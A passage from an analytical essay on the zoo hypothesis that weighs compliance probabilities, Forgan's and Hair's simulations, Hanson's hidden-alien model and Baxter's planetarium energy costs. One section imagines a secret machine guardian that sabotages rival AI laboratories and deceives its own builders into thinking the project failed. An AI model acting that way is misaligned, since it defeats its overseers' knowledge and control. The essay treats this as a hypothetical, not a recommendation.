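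The medical case for Brazil's no-contact policy doesn't carry over easily to the zoo hypothesis either. FUNAI's staff can't meet isolated people without risking giving them a fatal disease, but a distant civilisation could introduce itself by radio with no risk of infection.

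## Whether the zoo needs every civilisation to comply

The zoo hypothesis requires every civilisation able to contact us to choose not to, because any one of them could end our isolation with one radio message or one ship. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011) therefore treats uniformity of motive as the hypothesis's most basic assumption.

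Hart illustrated the same objection with imaginary planets, in a passage that Wright and colleagues quote at length. The inhabitants of Vega III might have had no interest in travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants in 599,000 BC could have felt differently. We would also still need to explain why nobody came from Procyon IV or Sirius II.

Wright and colleagues call this mistake the "monocultural fallacy", which means taking a motive that could plausibly govern one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species throughout the Galaxy's history. The same objection appears in *Star Maker*, the novel that anticipated the zoo hypothesis. Its narrator remarks that "different kinds of races were apt to have different policies for the galaxy", a line that Crawford and Schulze-Makuch quote, according to Centauri Dreams. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial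 Intelligence* (2021) adds that many of the behaviours people attribute to all aliens aren't even universal among humans. For example, missionaries and miners break our own no-contact rules.

### How small chances add up

Let *p* be the chance that a given civilisation breaks the silence at some point, and *N* the number of civilisations that could. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one of them breaks it is

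1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of a breach is 63% for 100 civilisations and over 99% for 500. Even if each of the 500 were 99.9% reliable, the chance would be 39%. Silence is more likely than not only if *p* is below roughly 0.69/*N*, which is about 0.14% for 500 civilisations and about one in 14 billion for the ten billion that Crawford derived from the most optimistic assumptions.

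Hart's point about the Vegans makes this worse, because a civilisation that lasts longer has more chances to change its mind. If 100 civilisations last a million years each, they have a combined 100 million years in which one of them could break the rule. For there to be an even chance that none does, the chance of a given civilisation breaking it in a given year must be no more than about one in 144 million.

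But not every breach would matter to us. A radio message that reached the Earth in the age of the dinosaurs would have broken the rule without ending the silence. So when we apply the formula to messages, we should count only the civilisations whose signals could have arrived in the century or so that we have had radio. If we apply it to settlement instead, we have to count every civilisation that could have taken over the Earth in the last few billion years. Each civilisation's *p* should also be lower for settlement, because settling a planet takes much more energy and material than sending a message.

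### When civilisations don't decide separately

The formula's weakest assumption is that civilisations decide independently. If the 500 civilisations instead belong to five blocs, and each bloc decides as one, with a 1% chance of breaking the silence, the chance of a breach falls from over 99% to about 5%.

A shared norm could help even more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every civilisation inherits a rule it will never break, and a 70% chance that they all decide independently as before (the numbers are invented). With 500 civilisations, the chance of silence is just over 30%, instead of under 1%. It stays at about 30% with five million civilisations, because adding members doesn't weaken a rule that nobody breaks. The argument then depends on whether 30% is a reasonable probability for such a rule, which we can't work out from the formula.

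Policing works by lowering *p*. If the police stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the chance that at least one of the 500 independent civilisations gets through to us is only 5%. If they stop 90 of every 100, the chance rises to 39%.

Ships are much easier to police than messages. A ship travels slower than light, so a guard who sees it leave may have time to send a warning ahead. No warning can overtake a radio signal, so the guards would have to stop the transmission before it began, or station equipment near the Earth that could block it on arrival.

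### The first civilisation's head start

A shared norm might come from the first civilisation to emerge. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, simulated when civilisations would appear in order to see how long the earliest ones might have had the Galaxy to themselves.

Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) explains the timetable Hair used. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver had estimated that planets began forming about 9.3 billion years ago. If life took 600 million years to start, as Hair assumed it did on Earth, and another 3.7 billion to produce complex land animals, conditions have been right for intelligence for about 5 billion years.

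Hair drew the arrival times from a bell curve. Most civilisations appear near the middle of such a curve and few appear early, so the gap between the first arrival and the second can be very long. With 10,000 civilisations and a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, one of the settings Hair used, the first would be alone for about 370 million years on average. That figure is a standard statistical estimate, not Hair's own. Near the peak, a new civilisation would appear roughly every 400,000 years.

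Even at a thousandth of the speed of light, a ship could cross the Galaxy, a distance of about 100,000 light years, in 100 million years. The first civilisation could therefore reach the second one's planet long before anybody there evolved. Hair suggests that it might establish a taboo against taking over inhabited worlds, and that each later civilisation would pass this taboo on to the next. The founder would only have to be the first to spread the taboo over a large part of the Galaxy. It wouldn't have to survive, or even be the first civilisation to arise. Hair argues that uniformity of motive would then no longer be a problem.

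His simulation shows that an early civilisation would have had the opportunity to do this, but gives no reason to think it would have wanted to. The same head start would let it settle every habitable planet, and Hair himself asks whether the second civilisation would be allowed to evolve at all. A taboo would also have to survive for hundreds of millions of years among species with nothing else in common, when very few human institutions have lasted even two thousand years.

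### Whether the chain of influence breaks

Forgan objected that Hair had considered when civilisations arise but not where. Influence can't travel faster than light, so a civilisation on the far side of the Galaxy might develop its own customs before hearing about anyone else's. To test for this, he defined a hegemony parameter for each civilisation and the next one to appear:

*H* = *c*²(time gap)² − (distance)²,

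where *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it, so the younger one grows up under its influence. If *H* is negative, the younger civilisation starts out on its own.

Suppose two civilisations are 10 kiloparsecs apart, or about 32,600 light years. If the second appears 20,000 years after the first, light from the first has travelled only 6.1 kiloparsecs, and *H* is about −62 square kiloparsecs. If the second appears a million years after the first, *H* is about +93,900 square kiloparsecs.

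Forgan applied this test to two models. In the simpler one, he scattered civilisations at random around a ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy, a region that includes the Sun and may suit life best. He used 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilisations, drew their arrival times from Hair's bell curves, and ran each of five settings 10,000 times. He reports that *H* switched rapidly between positive and negative, so the chain of influence broke repeatedly.

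The other, more realistic model simulated a galaxy of stars with ages, masses and compositions like those in the Milky Way, gave some of them planets, and followed the development of life on those planets. Forgan ran it 30 times with strict conditions for complex life, which made civilisations scarce, and 30 times with looser ones. The chain broke at least once in every run with scarce civilisations. When civilisations were plentiful, *H* was negative almost throughout. He concluded that the Galaxy would contain several separate spheres of influence. A single long-lived early civilisation might repair the breaks, but he considered that improbable.

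### A problem with the units

The paper equates an *H* of about 2,000 with roughly 50 million years of signalling before the next civilisation can listen. This is wrong in the units Forgan used, which are kiloparsecs for distance and millions of years for time. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, which in these units is a distance of 45 kiloparsecs. Light travels about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years, so it would cover that distance in about 150,000 years.

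The figure is near 50 if light travels one kiloparsec per million years, which is about 300 times too slow. At the true speed, a gap of just one million years gives an *H* above 90,000, yet the paper reports values of about 2,000 in a model whose gaps reach 300 million years. This suggests that light was also too slow in the simulation, although confirming it would require checking the program.

The results below are a new estimate using the ring model, not Forgan's own results. Two random points on the ring are about 10 kiloparsecs apart on average, so a link breaks if the next civilisation appears within about 33,000 years. The standard deviation of the arrival times is 1.5 billion years.

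| Civilisations | Expected broken links | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | About 600 | Practically zero |

Forgan's conclusion still holds for a crowded Galaxy, where a complete chain is almost impossible, though about 94% of the links are intact even with 10,000 civilisations. It fails for 100 civilisations because they usually form an unbroken chain. His more realistic model can't be corrected without its data, but his claim that the chain breaks even when civilisations are scarce is now doubtful.

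Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light lower the chance that the chain holds for 100 civilisations from 94% to about 54%. Forgan also considered ships no faster than our own, which he put at about a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. Those ships would take over three billion years to cover 10 kiloparsecs, so he was right that visits at that speed couldn't spread a common culture.

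A positive *H* also doesn't guarantee that anybody is still transmitting. With 100 civilisations, even at the busiest time a new one appears only about every 38 million years. To instruct its successor, each civilisation must last that long or leave machines behind to do it. The danger in a sparse Galaxy is that a civilisation dies out before the next one appears, whereas in a crowded Galaxy some appear too close together in time for light to travel between them.

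### One club or many cliques

In a later model, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Forgan added civilisations' lifetimes and examined when they would all belong to one culturally connected group and when they would split into several. The paper cites the 2011 conclusion without correcting the units.

The model places civilisations between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's centre and draws their arrival times and lifetimes from bell curves. It then sorts them into groups.

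1. The earliest civilisation becomes the leader of a group.
2. Each later civilisation joins if the leader's signal could reach it before it emerged, and if the two could communicate before either died out.
3. The earliest civilisation left over becomes the leader of a new group, and the process repeats until every civilisation has a group.

Forgan ran each combination of settings 30 times and averaged the results. When civilisations lasted about 100,000 years and their arrival times had a standard deviation of one million years, the number of groups settled at around three once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, nearly every civilisation was in a group by itself until there were more than 300 civilisations.

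In Forgan's model, a single club forms more easily when civilisations arrive close together, because a long gap usually means that the first is dead before another can join it. Hair's argument instead depends on a long gap, which gives the first civilisation time to prepare before others arrive. Forgan thinks closely spaced arrivals are unlikely, because something would have to synchronise evolution on planets all over the Galaxy. Gamma-ray bursts, huge explosions that might sterilise many planets and so restart evolution on them together, reach no more than a few kiloparsecs.

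With 500 civilisations, the average lifetime had to exceed about 250,000 years before a single club could form. But the paper's abstract gives the required lifetime as several million years, and its conclusions give it as much more than one million. The longer figures fit the grouping rule better. Even if arrival times had a standard deviation of one million years, 500 arrivals would be spread over about six million years. A leader that lasted 250,000 years would be gone before most of the others appeared, so 250,000 years is best read as a minimum.

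The rule also leaves out what Hair had in mind, a tradition that each civilisation passes to the next. A civilisation that learned everything from one of the leader's followers, but never heard from the leader, counts as an outsider. The model therefore tests only whether civilisations learned directly from the same leader.

Forgan also concludes that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would fail to unite the Galaxy. This is hard to reconcile with the speed of light, because a signal crosses the 20 kiloparsecs of his habitable zone in about 65,000 years. A civilisation that never stopped transmitting would reach every civilisation that appeared after that. His test used more variable lifetimes, which produces a few very long-lived civilisations but doesn't ensure that the earliest is one of them.

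Both papers also make the zoo hypothesis easier to satisfy by assuming that a civilisation absorbs another's values just by hearing from it. In the later paper, Forgan acknowledges that a group may change its mind about a treaty as new members join. Separate groups might also merge, or agree to differ. His models show which civilisations could have influenced which others, but the zoo hypothesis needs more than the possibility of influence.

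### Would everyone reach the same ethics?

Civilisations might also adopt the same rule against interference without ever hearing from one another. Perhaps any species that survives long enough to cross interstellar space has had to learn restraint, because the reckless ones destroy themselves first. This could remove many of the civilisations most likely to break the rule.

But a species can be careful with its own weapons and still think it should help its neighbours, as the Culture does in Banks's novels. To survive, a civilisation must avoid destroying itself, but that has little bearing on whether it should talk to strangers. The filter would also have to be extremely strict, because even if it made 499 of 500 civilisations always obey, the last one could still send a message.

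Wright and colleagues consider another solution, that very few spacefaring species have ever existed, so only a few need to agree. They reply that this amounts to conceding Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare. I think they're right about the number of species, but the zoo hypothesis is compatible with that, because it is most believable with very few keepers.

### Enforcement by the strongest

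Centauri Dreams traces the idea of a "pre-emptive civilisation" to the physicist Ronald Bracewell. Such a civilisation arrives early and imposes its rules on everyone who comes later. The others don't have to share its motives, as long as they can't defy it. Forgan thinks that if a common policy exists, a dominant group most likely imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of the rest.

An enforcer answers the monocultural fallacy but raises a moral problem. To keep other civilisations from interfering with us, it has to interfere with them, wherever a ship or message could set out. Our undisturbed development would depend on a power that denies other civilisations control over their own foreign policy.

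Enforcement is also slow. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) counts the finite speed of light as a challenge to any coordinated effort to avoid contact. If a civilisation 10 kiloparsecs from the enforcer's capital decides to contact us, the news takes about 33,000 years to arrive, and orders take just as long to come back. The enforcer would need local agents who could act without orders, and it would have to trust them for as long as the rule lasted.

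*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) gives another reason to doubt complete control. In its simulations, one civilisation could hold the entire galaxy indefinitely only if *R*₀, the model's measure of how strongly civilisations spread, was infinite. Even with an *R*₀ of 3 or more, large pockets often ended up without colonies. In one run a dominant civilisation left a small one alive, which the paper takes as support for the zoo hypothesis. But the large civilisation stopped expanding because it had run out of colonisation attempts or suitable planets within reach, not out of restraint. An enforcer might also control a region with patrols without settling every planet in it, so the result is stronger evidence against total occupation than against policing.

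*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) tries to remove the need for enforcement by proposing that artificial intelligences dominate space and merge whenever two of them meet, because each gains more from absorbing the other's intelligence than from any other strategy. The resulting network would contain no rogues. It would then resemble a lone guardian, which faces a different form of the compliance problem. The argument is weak in assuming that every pair would choose to merge. A network tens of thousands of light years wide also can't think as one mind. Its parts would spend millennia acting on old information, and they could diverge in that time.

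### A cordon around one star

The zoo may work even if civilisations elsewhere in the Galaxy don't comply. Forgan allows that the Earth could lie in a region held by a "conservative clique" that avoids contact, whatever other groups do. If 500 civilisations were spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across, a circle of radius 1,000 light years around the Sun would contain 0.2 of them on average. One group could plausibly guard a region that size, and there might be no other civilisation inside it to persuade.

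Whoever runs the zoo would still have to turn settlers away. Centauri Dreams describes a simulation by Hair and Andrew Hedman in which colonists gradually filled the gaps they had left behind, and the largest remaining gap inside settled space was only about 30 light years across. If the Galaxy is full of settlers, then, a wide empty region around the Earth is unlikely to exist unless somebody keeps it empty.

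Brin also pointed out that stars at different distances from the Galaxy's centre orbit at different rates, so our neighbours change. Over billions of years this would bring many different civilisations close to us, and Centauri Dreams infers that the rule would have to be almost Galaxy-wide after all. That follows if the neighbours enforce the rule from their home planets, but not if the guards travel with the Sun. The change of neighbours also matters much less if they have to hide for only a few thousand years, as Wandel suggested, because a star moving past us at 30 kilometres per second covers just half a light year in 5,000 years.

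Messages are harder for a cordon to stop, because a transmitter outside it doesn't have to send anything through a checkpoint. Forgan notes that a neighbouring group could ignore the local rule with impunity. The guards' best protection is that most outsiders don't yet know there is anyone here to call. Astronomers anywhere in the Galaxy might have detected life on Earth long ago, but our radio signals have travelled only about 100 light years. Somebody farther away could still send messages to every living planet on the chance of an answer, and the guards would have to block them or hope that nobody tries. In another century our signals will have reached stars 200 light years away, and about eight times as many systems could know about us.

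## Whether a single guardian escapes the compliance problem

Forgan named two circumstances in which civilisations could enforce a policy of no contact with the Earth. Either a universal treaty binds all of them, or only one of them is within range. His simulations dealt with the first case. In the second, the single civilisation does not have to persuade any others to comply.

### What a monopoly removes

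Bostrom argues that all singletons, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems. His examples include arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. In an arms race, each side may prefer that nobody had the weapon, but builds it for fear that the other side will. Hiding from a young civilisation could fail for the same reason. Every keeper might prefer to leave us alone, but one that expects a neighbour to make contact and win our loyalty has a reason to make contact first. A singleton lacks that reason because it has no such neighbour.

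A single guardian reduces *N* to one in the formula for independent civilisations. If each civilisation has a 1% chance of breaking the silence at some point, the chance of a breach drops from over 99% with 500 civilisations to 1% with a single guardian.

A singleton could be a democratic republic whose citizens have conflicting goals, and a candidate could win an election there by promising to make contact with Earth. The 1% has to include that possibility.

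### Keeping a rule for a million years

The 1% also has to cover the guardian's whole career, which may be very long. Let *h* be the chance that a guardian abandons its rule in any given year. If *h* is small and never changes, the chance that it keeps the rule for *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*hT*).

If *h* is one in 100,000, the guardian has a 90% chance of keeping its rule for 10,000 years and a 37% chance of keeping it for 100,000. The chance falls to about one in 22,000 over a million years.

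With *N* independent guardians, the exponent becomes −*hNT*. A single guardian reduces *N* to 1, but the chance of failure still grows with time. A single guardian is much more likely to succeed if Wandel is right that keepers need to hide only from technological societies, because *T* is then shorter. Over 5,000 years, the guardian in the example has a 95% chance of success.

Assuming a constant *h* can be misleading. Suppose half of all possible guardians never change their minds, and the other half have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year (the numbers are invented). Putting the average of the two rates into the formula gives less than a 1% chance that a guardian lasts 10,000 years, but the true chance is about 50%, because all of the steadfast half last that long. So the main question is whether a guardian could be that steadfast.

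Nobody knows whether a single guardian would escape the compliance problem. *What is lock-in?* cites the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they don't change over time. That definition would describe such a guardian, but it doesn't establish whether one is possible. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. *Weak point in “most important century”* belongs to a series that relies on the idea that AI could keep societies stable for billions of years, and it describes its main discussion of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy".

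One advantage a machine has over a dynasty is that it can store its rule in several places and repair any copy that differs from the rest. With five copies, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of damage in a year, the chance that a majority are damaged before an annual check is about one in 100 million. But this protects the rule only against accidents. If new evidence leads one copy to conclude that hiding does us more harm than good, the other four will probably conclude the same, since they all reason the same way.

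### Agents who go native

A guardian may also need subordinates. A machine on Earth could perhaps do without them, because a signal can reach the other side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second. But a guardian based 1,000 light years away has to let somebody here make decisions, because its orders would take at least 1,000 years to arrive.

Suppose a single guardian has 1,000 agents near the Earth, and each has a one in a million chance per year of revealing the secret. Together they have a one in 1,000 chance per year, and the secret has less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years. A guardian with many agents therefore still has a compliance problem. It is better off than a civilisation that depends on other civilisations to keep the secret, because it can choose or design its agents and have them watch one another. If the agents stop 99 of every 100 attempts to reveal the secret,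 its chance of lasting 5,000 years rises to 95%.

Agents who watch people for a long time may also come to sympathise with them, as Rozhenko and Rumata did. Their failures to comply would then not be independent, since a famine or war on Earth could tempt all of them to intervene at once.

### Hanson's hidden aliens

The economist Robin Hanson developed a model of a single hidden power, which included disloyal agents, in blog posts from 2021 onward. He wanted to work out what would have to be true if some UFOs were alien craft. At the time he doubted that aliens were visiting the Earth, according to Econlib's *Alien Bet*.

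In *UFOs – What The Hell?* (2021), Hanson supposes that life began on a planet he calls Eden, through an event that happens only once per million galaxies. A rock from Eden then carried simple life to the stellar nursery where the Sun was forming among thousands of other stars. Life spread through the nursery, and the stars drifted apart. Millions of years ago, a civilisation arose on one of the planets, found its star's siblings and travelled to them to see whether another civilisation would appear.

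The shared origin explains why aliens could be near us in an otherwise empty universe, and why only one civilisation has to keep the rule. Hanson considered a Galaxy full of aliens who all agree to hide, but found it too much like a conspiracy theory. In *Give Tyler His Due*, he makes a similar point against the economist Tyler Cowen's rival account, in which the visitors have many separate origins. He objects that Cowen doesn't explain why none of these visitors has made a big visible mark on the universe.

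In Hanson's account, the sibling civilisation left no such mark because a strong central government forbids its people to colonise aggressively or take planets and stars apart, perhaps for environmental reasons or to protect its control. It wants us to follow the same rule but is reluctant to kill or conquer us, so its agents show us brief glimpses of impressive craft. We are supposed to come to see the visitors as high-status members of our tribe, and eventually to copy them. They don't talk to us because we would ask questions and hate some of the answers. The government also worries that agents with too much freedom might "go native" and let us persuade them to expand, so it may have approved the whole plan long in advance.

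As in Deardorff's embargo, the agents guide people covertly by letting them suspect that somebody is there while hiding the agents' aims.

### Objections to the model

Many critics find the half-hiding absurd. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, collects examples, including Isaac Asimov's remark that nobody would pilot ships across such distances just to play games with us for decades. Lane replies that these critics imagine large ships whose crews set out because they had heard of us. A very old civilisation could have sent something much smaller, long before humans existed.

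The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also starts from small machines but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a statement reposted as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023), he argues that aliens could do all their surveillance with robots the size of bacteria and would not need large visible vehicles. He had bet $150,000 against $1,000 that no past sighting would turn out within five years to have a worldview-shattering origin. He also rejects Hanson's story about status. He argues that aliens who wanted to shape our opinions and had no rule against interfering could rewrite our brains, and that even aliens who only wanted our respect would have better methods than disreputable UFO stories.

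*Point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* answers that a wish to hide needn't be absolute. Visitors might usually stay out of sight but show themselves to prevent a nuclear war, or let us get used to them slowly, as field researchers do with apes. The reply also points out that our own existence rules out nearby aliens who would have harvested the solar system for material, so any nearby aliens must be of some quieter kind.

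That is correct, but it helps Hanson less than it seems to, because our existence rules out the greedy aliens without changing the relative odds of quiet aliens and an empty Galaxy. The reply is stronger on flexible motives, although flexibility is a problem for a model of a rule that has lasted millions of years, since each exception is another chance for the secret to get out.

In *On UFO-as-Aliens Priors*, Hanson gave each of four steps in his model a chance of at least 10%, assuming the steps before it: life reached the Earth in the Sun's stellar nursery, a sibling star produced a long-lived civilisation first, that civilisation restrained itself and came here to restrain us, and it behaves as UFOs seem to. The product is at least one in 10,000, before considering the sightings. Many people doubted the last step. Hanson replied that human societies also do things that seem pointless,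 so we shouldn't expect to predict what an alien one would do. A reader objected that if we have no idea what aliens want, we should spread our confidence over a huge range of behaviours, which leaves very little for this one. The reader is right, because Hanson's reply is a reason to doubt every detailed prediction, including his own. If the last step has a chance of one in 1,000 and the others stay at 10%, the total drops to one in a million.

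The government's age is a more serious problem for using the model to defend a lone guardian. For its rule to have an even chance of lasting three million years, the chance of the government abandoning it in any given year would have to be below one in 4.3 million. Hanson suggests that such an old civilisation may have lost much of its flexibility, which would help to explain how a rule could last that long. The same rigidity would also make it a poor judge of a species that went from relying on horses to building nuclear weapons within a lifetime.

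The plan may not work either. Hardly anyone has concluded from decades of sightings that we should stay out of other solar systems. If we start to colonise anyway, Hanson's aliens will have to explain themselves or stop us.

### Preventing a second guardian

Other singletons would eventually face the same choice. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, and a species that learns to build starships or superintelligent machines may become such a threat. A guardian can therefore leave us alone while we are too weak to challenge it. Once we can, it must limit our technology or risk losing its monopoly, unless it is so far ahead that nothing we could build would threaten it.

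Lane's own hypothesis is a violent version of this. He argues that any rational civilisation will want to survive and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. It might therefore study inhabited planets in secret and destroy potential rivals before they become an imminent danger. A guardian that cared about us wouldn't do that, but would have a similar reason to act early, because a rival is easiest to stop before it exists.

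It may be thousands of years before an alien guardian has to deal with anyone else who could end the silence. A machine guardian would have this problem from its first day, because its builders have shown that such a machine is possible and others could build one too. It could use covert guidance to stop them, by making another laboratory's experiments fail, steering investors towards other projects, or helping politicians who want to ban the research. If it only watched, there could soon be several such machines, each able to end the silence.

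The guardian's builders are another difficulty, because at least some of them know it exists. If 100 people know and each has a 1% chance per year of telling, the secret has only a 37% chance of lasting a year. People can do much better when they share a strong reason to keep quiet. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes in the Second World War, and the public learned little about it until the 1970s. But most of them knew only their own part of the work, and they stayed silent because they had agreed to. A machine whose builders haven't agreed to keep its secret would have to deceive them into believing that the project had failed.

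### Would one machine get far enough ahead?

All of this assumes that a single machine gains a lead nobody can challenge, but leads in AI have so far been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of language model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, as of about June 2026, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

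Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models would be especially hard to suppress because an aspiring guardian would have to find every copy.

The AI race is also weak evidence against a machine that already rules in secret. AI is the technology such a machine would most need to hold back, yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A guardian worried about rivals should have acted by now, though one with a big enough lead might not mind yet.

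None of this settles what happens later. The index measures test scores, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular tests. The Decoder reports how long each model stayed at the top, not each company, so some of the 17 changes may be a company's new model replacing its old one. A company could also keep a better model private. More importantly, a model can top a ranking without the power to stop its competitors, which a singleton needs.

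A short lead could also become more valuable if AI systems took over AI research. If they made it 20 times as fast (an invented figure), a seven-week head start would equal 140 weeks of progress at the old speed, or nearly three years. The followers would speed up too once they reached the same point, so the leader would have to stop them within those seven weeks. Bostrom describes the possibility of an agency making a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and using its superiority to keep others from catching up. Whether seven weeks would be enough depends on how much a machine can do in the physical world in that time, which a ranking of language models doesn't measure.

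A singleton might also form without anyone winning a race. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, states and international bodies. He notes that cryptography could counter this trend by making central control harder.

### When nobody can overrule the guardian

Bostrom worries mainly that a singleton might turn out badly. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. The other states' technology may also reach it, and their success may inspire reformers. A bad singleton has no such neighbours, and if it is also hidden, the people under it don't know there is a policy to reform.

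Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. People could then learn from one another's mistakes, but less easily from the guardian's, because those would affect every society at once. If the guardian wrongly believed that news of its existence would cause a collapse, it would hide from all of them, and none could show it was wrong.

The drift formula applies equally to good and bad rules. A guardian with a one in 100,000 chance each year of abandoning its rule will keep it for 100,000 years on average, even if the rule was always a mistake. Anything that makes the guardian more faithful to its rule also makes its errors last longer, unless it can tell good reasons to change from bad ones without an outsider to check its reasoning. A second civilisation within range could ruin the zoo with one message, but without one, nobody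 could stop the keeper if it began to mistreat us.

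## The planetarium hypothesis and the cost of a false sky

Guards around our star could turn back ships, but they could hardly stop every radio message from outside. *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, by the novelist Stephen Baxter (2001), avoids this problem by suggesting that we might be living in an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual-reality "planetarium", that gives us the illusion that nobody else exists.

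Baxter's keeper manufactures evidence as well as withholding it, which is morally different from the silence of Ball's keepers. But it avoids two of the zoo's difficulties. The physicist Stephen Webb, in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?*, objects to the zoo that civilisations might well keep the Earth free from development, but would hardly stop all their activity elsewhere on our account. Baxter raised the same point in a talk at a British science fiction convention in April 2001. According to Susan Stepney's notes on the convention, *Paragon*, he wondered why we don't see the "lights in the towns outside the fence". In a planetarium, civilisations could be active elsewhere without our noticing, because we see only what the keeper shows us.

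The keeper also doesn't need other civilisations to agree, because their messages never reach us. One keeper is therefore enough, provided it can stop outsiders from breaking in. The drawback is that the keeper has to produce everything we would otherwise observe in the real sky.

### A screen, a world or a sketch

One kind of planetarium is a physical screen around real people on a real planet, like the painted dome over the town in the film *The Truman Show*. If the screen were 100 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, or 100 times as far away as the Earth is, even a sheet weighing one gram per square metre would have about half the mass of the Earth.

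A painted screen wouldn't be enough either, because the nearest star should appear in a slightly different direction from a distant probe than from the Earth. Each patch of the screen therefore has to send different light in different directions. According to the notes on Baxter's talk, the keeper must also fake cosmic rays and neutrinos, which pass through almost anything. Comets and probes must appear to cross the screen. Sunlight would also warm the screen to about 40 degrees above absolute zero (40 K), but its inner face has to look like empty space at 2.7 K.

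In a fully simulated world, a computer calculates the Earth and everything on it. It may feed the result to real brains, as in the film *The Matrix*, or the people may be part of the calculation too. In that second case, the keeper has made the species and any dangers it faces, rather than finding a young species and deciding to protect it.

A third kind of planetarium computes in detail only what somebody observes. The material 3,000 kilometres beneath our feet can be modelled roughly until a seismologist measures a wave that has passed through it. This saves a great deal of computation, but the keeper has to know what everyone is about to look at.

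### From information to energy

Baxter considered a perfect simulation, one that no conceivable test could distinguish from the original. He estimated how much information it might have to contain, then how much energy a computer would need to handle that information.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on the information in any object. An object of energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold at most

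*I* = 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For ordinary matter *E* is the mass multiplied by *c*². As Webb puts it, nature allows about 2.5 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. A single hydrogen atom could encode about a megabit.

The Earth has a radius of 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and a mass-energy of 5.4 × 10⁴¹ joules. The formula gives 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits, or about 10⁷⁵.

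By Landauer's limit, erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) cites a 2012 experimental test of this principle by Bérut and colleagues. At 2.7 K the minimum is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit, so erasing the Earth's 10⁷⁵ bits once takes about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules, equivalent to the mass-energy of 140,000 Suns.

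Baxter concluded that a Type III civilisation, one with the resources of a galaxy, could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation, but that no conceivable simulator could do this for a connected human culture spanning about 100 light years.

### Checking the sizes

The notes on Baxter's talk list intermediate results for simulations, with a radius of 100 kilometres for a Type I civilisation, 6,000 kilometres for Type II and 100 AU for Type III. They define the types by control over the mass-energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. A listener took these notes during the talk, so they are weaker evidence than the published article. Webb agrees on the 100 AU figure but describes the Type I simulation as covering 10,000 square kilometres of the Earth's surface to a height of about one kilometre. He adds that a Type II simulation could have fooled Columbus, but that Captain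 Cook's voyages might have exposed it.

The table below shows a new calculation, not Baxter's. It assumes that the computer erases the maximum information once, at 2.7 K, and that the civilisation can convert all of its planet, star or galaxy into energy. Webb gives no temperature for Baxter's figures, so they can be compared with these only roughly.

| Simulated region | Cost (joules) | Mass-energy available (joules) | Cost as a multiple of what is available |
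|---|---|---|---|
| Square of rock, 100 km on each side and 1 km thick | 1.3 × 10⁴² | Earth: 5.4 × 10⁴¹ | 2.4 |
| Square of rock, 6,000 km on each side and 1 km thick | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ | Sun: 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 |
| The whole Earth | 2.5 × 10⁵² | Milky Way: 2.3 × 10⁵⁹ | One nine-millionth |
| Sphere of radius 100 AU, including the Sun | 2 × 10⁶⁴ | Milky Way: 2.3 × 10⁵⁹ | 85,000 |
| Sphere 100 light years across, holding about 1,000 Suns' worth of matter | 6 × 10⁷¹ | Visible universe: 2.7 × 10⁷¹ | 2.3 |

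The first two sizes in the notes make sense as the sides of a thin square layer, but not as radii. A solid ball of rock with a radius of 100 kilometres would require about 1,400 times the Earth's mass-energy. A square with sides of 100 kilometres covers the 10,000 square kilometres that Webb reports, so the note-taker or the speaker probably simplified.

The 100 AU figure is harder to reproduce. On these assumptions, a galaxy's mass-energy would be enough to simulate a sphere that size only if the sphere held no more than about four Earths' worth of perfectly simulated matter. The Sun and the giant planets would have to be images. Baxter may have assumed this, or he may have assumed a much colder computer.

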